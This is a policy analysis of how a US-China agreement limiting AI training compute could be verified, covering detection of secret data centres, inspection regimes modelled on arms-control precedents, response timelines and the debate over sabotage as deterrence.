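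The site would also be small compared with known AI data centres. Huawei's Horinger site has 170 MW for its computers. xAI's Colossus needed about 300 MW in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

The next table shows the smallest site that could reach each limit in 180 days, using the same assumptions about chip speed as before.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed | Power at 1.4 kW each | Likely appearance from outside |
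|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft treaty's cap) | 160 | 0.2 MW | Two shipping containers with ordinary air conditioning |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 1,600 | 2.2 MW | A building with chillers like a hospital's |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 22 MW | A building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (roughly the largest runs of 2025) | 80,000 | 112 MW | A large industrial site with its own substation |

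These power figures will fall as chips improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing power per watt in AI supercomputers rose 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, 20,000 H100-equivalents of new chips would draw less than 9 MW in four years. Chinese chips are less efficient, so a site that uses them is easier to find. Horinger's figures work out at 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, so 20,000 H100-equivalents there would draw 42 MW.

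### Satellites, heat and electricity

The best clue in a satellite image is the cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers or large chillers are normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. In a test reported in *How to Catch a GPU*, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. A 10 MW data centre can power about 7,000 H100-equivalents at 1.4 kilowatts each.

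That result comes from one analysis and does not cover owners who are trying to hide. A government could put the chips in a mine or inside a working factory. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could then rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider ordinary industrial buildings the easiest disguise, because the equipment would arrive in normal deliveries and nobody would notice the staff. They found that a data centre on the seabed would be easier to spot during construction than in operation.

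A country could use infrared satellites to look for a secret data centre's waste heat. The older Landsat-8 has a resolution of 100 metres, so a 2,000-square-metre building fills only a fifth of one pixel. The commercial HotSat-2 has a resolution of 3.5 metres, which gives about 160 pixels for the same building. That should be enough to show that the building is unusually hot, but not to distinguish a data centre from other hot buildings, such as a glassworks. Clouds also block the view, and an owner could discharge the heat into a river.

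Building work can also reveal a secret data centre, because a site above 10 MW usually needs a substation, heavy cables and deliveries of cooling equipment before any chip runs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as independent evidence, since analysts can't rely on permits and company publications alone. Analysts may have little time to notice the work. In 2024, xAI installed the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in about four months, inside a former appliance factory.

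Electricity records could reveal a 10 MW data centre. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Few customers that use 10 MW have such steady demand, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories do. Finding a 0.1 MW site this way is impractical, because millions of ordinary businesses use that much. Access to the records is a greater problem, because they belong to utilities in the country under suspicion. A government that is hiding a data centre can falsify the records or give the site its own generators, though fuel deliveries might then reveal it.

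Satellites are the best-known example of what arms-control treaties call national technical means, a state's own ways of monitoring another without its help. Treaties from SALT I to New START authorise their use and forbid parties to interfere with it, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). An AI treaty could also ban disguising data centres. Putting a false roof over the cooling towers would then be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the data centre's chips were doing.

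### Purchases and staff

Trade records can reveal much smaller quantities of chips than satellites can. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which at the 2025 price of an H100 is around 430 chips, or an average of fewer than nine per shipment.

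Armed forces also leave records of what they buy. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published, and finds that the military is buying advanced American chips. But a military building a secret site would presumably not publish procurement documents for it.

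Purchase records usually show who bought AI chips but not where they are housed. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the sites that housed only 15%, though it was looking only for large sites. Much of the stock not traced to a company probably has innocent owners. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that on the order of a million chips might stay unaccounted for, which gives a very rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, less than half of its median estimate of the total smuggled into China.

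A secret site would also need people. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues point out that somebody has to fix many such faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable by hand. A site large enough to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need technicians around the clock, as well as researchers who know how to train a frontier model.

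Analysts could look for researchers who change jobs or suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. This kind of clue depends more on who joins a project than on how many chips it uses, so it could expose a fairly small project if famous researchers joined. It is weaker now that companies keep so much of their AI research private. A government could also let its researchers keep publishing harmless work, or have them work on the secret project remotely.

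### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A whistleblower could reveal a site of any size. But a larger site has more people who might talk. If each person who knows the secret has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − 0.995^N.

If each person who knows about a secret data centre independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 200 people and under 10% with 20. The 0.5% is invented, and the true figure would depend heavily on the country and on what happens to people who get caught. An American engineer can go to a newspaper or to Congress, while a Chinese engineer on a military project would risk prison and might fear for family members. Washington would therefore probably learn less from whistleblowers than Beijing would.

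*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects. It also suggests that world leaders publicly declare that taking part in such a project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work and have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are less sure. Insiders do sometimes talk, even about matters that could bring legal trouble. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays a story in which six people told reporters about a supply of banned chips. According to them, dealers took servers apart in South-East Asia and rebuilt them in China. These sources may be wrong, but satellites could not have revealed such details.

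Interviews let inspectors choose whom to question and compare several engineers' accounts of the same month's work. Like whistleblowing, interviews could expose a site of any size, but the inspectors first have to find somebody who knows about it, and a government can coach its staff or keep them away from the inspectors. Better lie detectors would help a great deal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends that governments sponsor research into them, while Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the technology.

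Spies, intercepted messages and hacking can also reveal a data centre of any size, though a project with more suppliers and staff gives an agency more to intercept. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* estimates that the United States has watched China's AI progress closely since about 2015. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also describes sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who accepts. Secret intelligence is hard to use in a treaty dispute, though, because showing the evidence may expose its source. It can also be wrong. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but inspectors who visited in May 1999 found empty tunnels.

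### Adding weak evidence together

Four poor sources can make a good one. Suppose satellites, purchase records, whistleblowers and intelligence each have a 30% chance of exposing a particular site in a year. If they are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7^4, or 24%. They therefore have a 76% chance of finding it in one year and

1 − 0.7^8 = 94%

in two. But a training run may take only six months. The chance of finding the site in that time is 1 − 0.7^2, or 51%, so the cheat would finish about half the time.

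The sources are unlikely to be independent, because the same precautions defeat several of them. An underground site on an army base hides the cooling equipment from satellites, and the base may have its own power and staff who are used to keeping secrets. In the extreme case, all four sources succeed or fail together, and the chance of detection in the first year is 30%, the same as with one source. If the same precautions keep working, a second year of monitoring does not raise that chance.

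In a less extreme example, half of secret sites are well hidden, and each source has a 5% chance per year of finding a given site. The other half are badly hidden, and the chance is 55%. Each source's average chance is still 30%, and the sources are independent among sites of the same kind.

| Time | All sources independent | Half the sites well hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 76% | 57% |
| Two years | 94% | 67% |
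| Five years | 99.9% | 82% |

After two years, almost all the sites that remain secret are well hidden, and a capable government would try to build sites like these. A fifth source that misses the same well-hidden sites as the first four would add little. Negotiators would gain more from a source that doesn't depend on how well a building is hidden, such as a reliable count of chips at the factory.

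Dependence between detection methods can also help the searchers. An insider can tell satellite analysts where to look, and the analysts can then go back through old images of the same place.

### The record of secret nuclear sites

States have hidden large technical projects before, and three of the best-known cases give some idea of how long such secrets last.

| Site | Start of construction | Discovery | Time hidden | What exposed it |
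|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran (uranium enrichment) | 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | One to two years | An Iranian exile group announced it |
| Fordow, Iran (uranium enrichment) | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | Two to three years | Western intelligence; Iran admitted it days before a public announcement |
| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | About six years | Photographs from inside the building |

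American officials later said they had been watching Fordow for years before the announcement, so the public dates may overstate how long the sites were secret. Syria's reactor had appeared in satellite images well before anyone outside knew what it was. The Syrians built a plain, box-shaped building around it, without the cooling tower that analysts would expect.

Together the three sites stayed hidden for about ten years, which is 0.3 discoveries per year of hiding. If the chance of discovery were constant, that would be

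1 − e^(−0.3) = 26%

in any one year, for all sources combined. The four-source example assumed more than that for each source separately. Three cases cannot support a precise rate, and the selection makes it look better than it was, since a site that nobody has found cannot appear in the table.

All three sites were discovered before they were fully operating, because nuclear plants take years to build. A secret data centre might need four months to fit out and six to finish a training run. If the chance of detection were 26% a year, the chance of finding it within those ten months would be only about 22%. A nuclear site can also release traces of uranium or plutonium that inspectors can pick up on a cloth years later, but a data centre leaves no such residue.

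Those searching for secret sites would have some advantages under an AI agreement that were missing in Iran and Syria. Neither country had agreed to let its rivals track every centrifuge from the factory, and neither ran a protected channel for whistleblowers. The United States and China would also be looking for each other's secret sites from the first day.

### How much could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has estimated how much computing power China could hide from an agreement. The estimate is part of a scenario, published in July 2026, in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. As quoted in the discussion of *Plan A*, the group's list of ideas for further research, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute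 (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

Of the 17 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, those shares come to between 17,000 and 240,000. Even 17,000 could perform more than 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, and 240,000 could reach 1.5 × 10^27, about three times the largest training runs of 2025. A country could divide the 240,000 among some 34 sites, each just under the 10 MW at which a data centre becomes recognisable in satellite images, though it would lose some efficiency.

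*Introducing Plan A* (2026) states the group's estimate as the share of existing chips that could be tracked down, which it puts at 98.5%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two countries would still have to trust each other's first declarations of how much compute they have. This is a serious objection to the 98.5%, because nobody can know what share of the chips they have found without knowing the total.

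Small and military sites would be the hardest to find. A site below 10 MW looks ordinary from above, and a military site already has fences, guards and an accepted reason for secrecy. Iran, for example, built Fordow inside a mountain on a Revolutionary Guard base. Inspectors might never get permission to enter a military site, and a refusal would be weak evidence of cheating, since every army has bases it will not show to a rival. If 160 chips are enough to break the draft treaty's cap in six months, a determined army could almost certainly hide them.

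One reply is that such sites matter little under a higher cap. A single site below 10 MW could not reach 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, because it would have fewer than half the chips it needed. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary of the AI Futures Project's plan, report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project could not keep pace with the open ones. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

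How much a small secret data centre matters depends on whether the declared projects keep growing. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, they grow under supervision, so a secret project with 1% of the world's chips falls further behind. Under a halt, the declared projects stop advancing and the secret one can overtake them. It would need fewer chips every year as training methods improved, and its researchers could work on methods that the agreement bans others from studying. Finding small sites therefore matters most under the strict halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

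## Who would inspect, and what would follow a violation?

If satellite images or an informer point to a suspicious building, inspectors need the right to enter it, and the other government needs a response ready in case the suspicion is right. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed inspections by an unspecified third party. Other proposals assign them to the two countries or to an international agency.

### Three possible inspectors

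Under mutual inspection, American inspectors would visit Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors would visit American ones. Each government would get its information first-hand and could act on it without anyone else's approval. The drawback is that each country would have to let its rival's employees into its data centres.

A neutral country could instead inspect both sides and tell each only whether the other was complying. American and Chinese commanders accepted a similar arrangement in the Korean armistice of 1953, which barred both sides from bringing in extra weapons and had teams from four neutral nations watch the ports. The American-led side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the Chinese and North Koreans chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The four often split two against two. In 1956 the American-led command ended the inspections in the South, complaining that the North had obstructed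 inspections.

An international agency would have its own staff and a governing board. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would harmonise national rules for AI companies and monitor whether countries follow them.

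An outside body can rely on a country's own regulators, which the Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* calls indirect verification. The inspected country will tend to prefer this because its regulators can protect its secrets, while the inspecting country will prefer direct access because it gives more reliable information. The US would learn little from a Chinese regulator's certificate for a Chinese army data centre, so a US-China deal probably needs direct access to at least the largest sites. The study takes no position on whether an international agency is desirable, but it observes that institutions are most valuable for complicated agreements among three or more states. The US and China could therefore start without one.

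The table compares the three. The speeds are rough guesses from the precedents discussed below.

| | Each inspects the other | Neutral third party | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the secrets | The rival's staff | A small outside team | Staff from many countries |
| Who can order a visit | The rival government | The third party, at either side's request | The agency, perhaps after a board vote |
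| Likely speed | Hours to days | Days | Days to months |
| Main weakness | Spying | Pressure from both sides | Leaks and deadlock |
| Closest precedent | Intermediate-range missiles | Korean armistice | Nuclear and chemical inspections |

### When Americans and Soviets inspected each other

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them while the other side's inspectors watched. For a short-notice inspection, a team announced its arrival 16 hours ahead and named the site only after landing. The host then had nine hours to get the team there. Each country also kept up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

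The Oxford study attributes the INF Treaty's rather high certainty to years of detailed negotiation and a focus on one kind of missile. A missile leaves its factory as one large object, whereas an AI chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work without moving. The INF inspections are therefore a good precedent for counting chips at factory gates and for surprise visits, but a weak one for checking what the chips compute.

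The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 may be more useful at this stage, because it came before the limits on nuclear tests took legal effect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it, partly because many in Washington doubted that the US could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought their own instruments to a test in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same in Kazakhstan. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite the experiment as an example of cooperation between intense rivals in their paper on AI cooperation.

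The two countries could run an AI version without agreeing to any limit on AI. Each would attach its own network taps and power meters to a small computing cluster in the other's territory. The host would run an agreed list of jobs and secretly break the rules in some of them, and both sides would learn how often the equipment detected the violations. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could advance research on verification that both trust.

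### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must admit IAEA inspectors. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, only volunteer some civilian sites for inspection. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) concludes that the agency is a model for monitoring regional powers, but that great powers have never accepted anything as invasive. The INF Treaty came closer to such inspections than this suggests, though it covered only missile sites.

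The agency has detected cheating but has no power to stop it. In 1992 its samples showed that North Korea's account of its plutonium was false. The agency asked to see two undeclared waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could only report the case to the UN Security Council. The United States and China both hold vetoes there, so if an AI agency had the same powers, each could block any penalty against itself.

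The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most intrusive rules. Its agency confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in 2023. Inspectors also visit private chemical plants. But verification depends heavily on members declaring everything they have. The agency removed Syria's declared stockpile in 2014, yet investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin in 2017.

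Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse the visit, but it may cover equipment unrelated to the complaint. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how the procedure would work against a great power. The host can also keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land. A crew could load 160 AI chips, housed in 20 servers of eight chips each, onto a truck in one night. Hiding 16,000 chips would require moving 2,000 servers in four and a half days, and the cooling plant and power lines would stay behind. A challenge inspection on these terms could probably enforce a training cap of 10^26 FLOP, but not the draft treaty's cap of 10^24.

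The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, its signatories thought verification was impossible but signed anyway, because a violation would not seriously threaten them. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme soon afterwards. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992. The case is good evidence against an AI ban without verification, but it is little evidence about one with inspections.

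### Access to an AI company

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposed the most direct form of mutual inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. The companies already collect most of these records for their own purposes, so governments could begin without waiting for sealed rooms or trusted chips.

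With this access, inspectors could enforce rules that cannot be enforced by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems that design their successors without human direction. They could look at the jobs using the most compute and ask what each was for. They could also measure how much a round of further training had improved a model, and block the model's release if the gain was too large.

The proposal is weakest on protecting companies' secrets. It argues that inspection would change little because rival states can already steal these secrets through hacking, bribery and ordinary staff turnover. That is at best partly true, since an inspector with access to the code could read the whole training method, while a spy gets only what is within reach. The proposal also cites the two decades in which Russians and Americans counted warheads in each other's bases, but counting warheads does not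 reveal how to build them.

Staffing would be hard too. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, so two inspectors on duty at each of 50 American sites would require 500 Chinese specialists. The IAEA covers the world with a few hundred inspectors. AI Frontiers suggests having AI agents search company records for possible violations, which would reduce the number of inspectors needed but raise the question of whose AI reads the code.

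International staff would not necessarily keep secrets better than national staff. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked under cover on the UN teams inspecting Iraq. Host countries can also interfere with staffing, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

The Oxford study proposes using software for most of the checking and calling in people only when the software cannot settle a doubt. A human assessor would examine the disputed material in a closed building and send out one bit, meaning "complies" or "does not". Because the assessor would remember the material, they might then have to stay away from government and AI company jobs for some years. In an extreme case, they might have to live and work in isolation. The study considers this unworkable in most situations.

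A third country may be more useful as the host of a data centre than as an inspector. The Oxford study proposes a neutral centre, perhaps in a country not closely aligned with either side, where the two governments would jointly control what goes in and out. Each might reserve the right to wipe the computers if it feared a raid. According to the study, the host would probably gain little power over either side, and even less if several countries each had such a centre.

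### Who else has to join, and should companies sign?

The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres on their own, but to count new chips reliably they would need help from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which produce chipmaking machines, processors and memory. They would also need help from countries such as Malaysia, where a Chinese or American company could otherwise rent chips beyond the inspectors' reach.

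These countries would want something in return. Belfield suggests rewarding them with access to chips, by allowing only countries whose AI rules the agency has certified to import advanced ones. This could work better for chips than for nuclear equipment, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59. A country that makes its own chips is harder to pressure, which matters most in China's case.

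The United States and China could run the regime at first, while the other countries supplied records and admitted inspectors to a few factories. An international agency would become more useful as membership grew, because a country such as Malaysia might object to American or Chinese officials inspecting its data centres but accept inspectors from an agency whose board it sat on.

Bremmer and Suleyman want technology companies to be parties to an AI agreement. In the nuclear and chemical agreements, governments sign and bind companies through national law. An American chemical plant, for example, admits foreign inspectors because a 1998 statute requires it to. Using national law has practical advantages for AI, because it would cover new companies automatically, while a list of signatory companies would soon be out of date. And if a company broke the law, its government would be answerable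 to the other country.

Companies still need a formal role, because they know how their data centres work. The IAEA agrees detailed procedures for individual plants, specifying what inspectors may measure and where they may go. AI companies could negotiate and sign similar site agreements under a treaty between governments. Belfield would add a penalty that affects companies quickly, with governments able to refuse to let a company assemble the chips for a frontier training run unless it accepts oversight.

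Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits are politically easier while companies, rather than governments, do most AI research. A government may be willing to let an outside body watch its companies, because that body's reports will be more credible abroad than the government's own assurances. But they doubt that companies will keep doing most of the research, and they warn against building a regime on the assumption that states will stay out of AI development.

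### The sceptics' reading of history

Dodge and Hochberg draw a more pessimistic lesson from arms control. Germany broke the disarmament terms of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, and the other powers knew but lacked the will to respond. The Soviet Union, by their account, had an extremely poor record of compliance, while American institutions prevented the United States from cheating. They also argue that an unscrupulous party learns more from an agreement than an honest party does. Their case builds on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* that meaningful arms control between such adversaries is politically impossible, because weapons are a symptom of political conflict.

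The Versailles case is a strong argument against an agreement with no planned response to violations, but a weaker one against verification, because the violations were detected. The Soviet record is also mixed. Moscow cheated for decades on the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspections, but it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty, with its many inspections. The INF Treaty also put American officers at the gate of a Soviet missile factory, so it probably did not reduce what Washington knew about Soviet missiles.

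Still, the right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. Inspections might not have caught the missile, because they covered only declared sites. American compliance is also less automatic than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The 1998 chemical weapons statute allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and it bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis.

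Dong, the Tsinghua scholar, answers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to arms control during the Cold War without first trusting each other. They used seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspection so that neither had to rely on the other's word. This is a fair reply to the claim that rivals cannot verify anything, but it does not address Gray's objection that they would not agree to limits that mattered.

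Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a testable version of that objection. They find no clear case in which great powers agreed to limit their work on a powerful weapon for which they had no ready substitute. Governments could ban biological weapons because they had nuclear ones. British analysts at the time thought germ warfare would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The two superpowers limited missile defences in 1972, when these worked poorly, and the United States left that treaty once the technology looked more promising. The INF Treaty also fits the pattern, since both countries kept missiles they could launch from aircraft, ships and submarines.

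If this pattern holds, a cap on advanced AI would be the first of its kind. But there are few test cases, because few technologies are both very powerful and impossible to replace. AI may also differ because it could endanger the country that builds it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that biological weapons were less useful because they could harm the side that used them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that whoever builds superintelligence might lose control of it. A government that believed this would give up much less by accepting a cap, because it would not expect to be able to use the superintelligence it gave up. The historical objection is therefore much weaker if leaders fear their own systems than if they regard AI as an ordinary weapon.

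Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss another approach, which American officials proposed for nuclear technology in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal report concluded that inspection alone could not provide security while nations competed, so an international body should do the dangerous work itself. For AI, a single international project would own the largest clusters. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a national training run was permitted, because any national cluster of that size would be a violation. But governments would give up much more sovereignty than under a cap, and the 1946 plan failed.

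### From suspicion to response

The mildest response to a suspected breach is to ask the other country to explain it. The INF Treaty set up a commission where officials could raise doubts in private, and an AI agreement would need one too, since many alarms would have innocent causes such as a broken network tap or a late report. A deadline for answers would stop a cheating country from using the talks to gain time. If the answers did not satisfy the country that asked, it could demand a challenge inspection. Refusing the inspection would have to count as a violation in itself, because otherwise the host could just keep inspectors out.

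The next step would be to cut off the violator's supply of chips. Against China, this would limit future capacity but not affect a training run in progress, which would use chips already in the country. A cut-off would be even harder to use against the United States, where Nvidia has its headquarters. China could restrict rare earth exports, but it has no comparable control over America's supply of chips.

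A licence system would act faster. The Oxford study describes chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a digital permit, a feature that chips already in use lack. If the other side issues the permits, a country that leaves the agreement may lose the use of its chips. That would deter cheating, but it would also let a rival shut down part of the country's economy. The two countries could split the key so that neither could issue a permit alone, though each could then block the other's permits.

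Every arms-control treaty allows withdrawal as a remedy. Withdrawing frees the honest party from the limit, but it also ends the inspections. Withdrawal would be less attractive if each country had moved part of its computing to neutral data centres, because a country that left would risk losing its chips there. The Oxford study suggests that the two countries could increase that share gradually and at the same pace.

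Disputes over arms-control violations have rarely moved quickly.

| Suspected violation | First open suspicion | What ended the dispute, or overtook it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1980 | Russia's admission in 1992 | 12 |
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, banned by the missile-defence treaty | 1983 | Soviet admission in 1989 | 6 |
| North Korean plutonium | 1992 | Nuclear test in 2006 | 14 |
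| Russian cruise missile | 2014 | American withdrawal in 2019 | 5 |

### Why detection has to come early

A government could safely argue for six years about a half-built radar, but a training run may finish in months, and the owner can then copy the weights. Finding a violation, confirming it, deciding on a response and carrying it out therefore has to take less time than the run.

Suppose evidence of a secret run reaches Washington 45 days after it begins. The two governments then spend 30 days on questions, the challenge inspection takes 5, and the response takes another 20, for a total of 100 days. The next table uses the same chip speeds as before and a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

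| H100s in the secret run | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Days left when the response takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 181 | 81 |
| 50,000 | 58 | None; the run ended 42 days earlier |
| 100,000 | 29 | None; the run ended 71 days earlier |

Larger sites are easier to find, so the first evidence might come sooner than day 45. But even if it came on the first day, a 55-day response would be almost too late for 50,000 chips and far too late for 100,000. The IAEA, which faces a similar problem, aims to detect the loss of bomb-ready material within about a month because a state could turn that material into a weapon within weeks.

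A country could also break out openly by withdrawing from the agreement. The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, but one declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^26 FLOP in the first month of such a notice period. The notice period would protect the other side only if inspectors stayed and the limits remained in force until the period ended.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that negotiators should compare how long it would take to discover a violation with how long it would take to reach breakout, and ask whether states could disrupt the programme in between. They add that timely detection is more likely to fail if the rules draw too fine a distinction between permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors can recognise a breach of a simple size limit immediately, but might argue for weeks about whether a job counts as "safety research". They also warn that caps could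 keep several countries close to a breakthrough at once, making it more likely that one of them cheats.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

If talks and penalties are too slow, a government might attack the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a deterrence regime based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

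The argument's first premise is that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, since sole possession might let the rival dominate everyone else. Data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide, so rivals could disrupt them. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* summarises the expected means as cyberattacks on foreign data centres or even strikes on the chips and power plants used for training. Each side would know that a bid for superintelligence would fail, and so would not make one.

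Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that a state would sabotage an AI project to pre-empt its success, not to retaliate, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want governments to agree on steps of escalation, discuss which projects would provoke an attack, and avoid protecting data centres so heavily that only missiles could stop them. Their clearest red line is a large fleet of AI systems that design the next generation without people. They also regard verification as part of the scheme, because states will not adopt it without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would provide.

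In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state from racing. The state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. If sabotage works nine times in ten, a state that races still has a one in ten chance of success, while a state that stops has none. The threat deters only if racing has some further downside, such as wasted money or the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping every race. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

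Other critics focus on timing and information. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals cannot reliably see each other's progress. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that MAIM assumes a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it is too late. Its author, Abecassis, thinks AI-run research could move from the red line to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that more transparency would allow states to set the red line earlier. They concede that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but attribute this to the race itself, which would have the same problem without MAIM. Their answer is reasonable, but MAIM would still depend on the kind of monitoring that a treaty would have to provide anyway.

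Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are only months apart in AI. If they are right, neither side would have a good enough reason to attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja think AI-run research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

The danger of escalation is harder to answer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become well protected against hacking and other sabotage, a missile strike will be the only remaining threat, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose restraint in protecting data centres, but weaker protection would also make the weights easier to steal. A mistaken attack is another risk. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements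 of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. One of them could bomb a data centre that was doing permitted work.

Sabotage would still be possible under a joint regime, and AI Frontiers relies on it as a fallback if either country refuses inspectors or later expels them. But inspections would make an attack on a harmless site less likely, and with an agreed definition of a violation, each side would know at what point it risked being attacked.

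Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the need for a fast response. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. A country that expected to survive a rival's temporary lead could take longer to check its evidence before acting. But nobody yet knows whether any country could survive a rival's superintelligence, and those who think none could will keep asking for detection within weeks.

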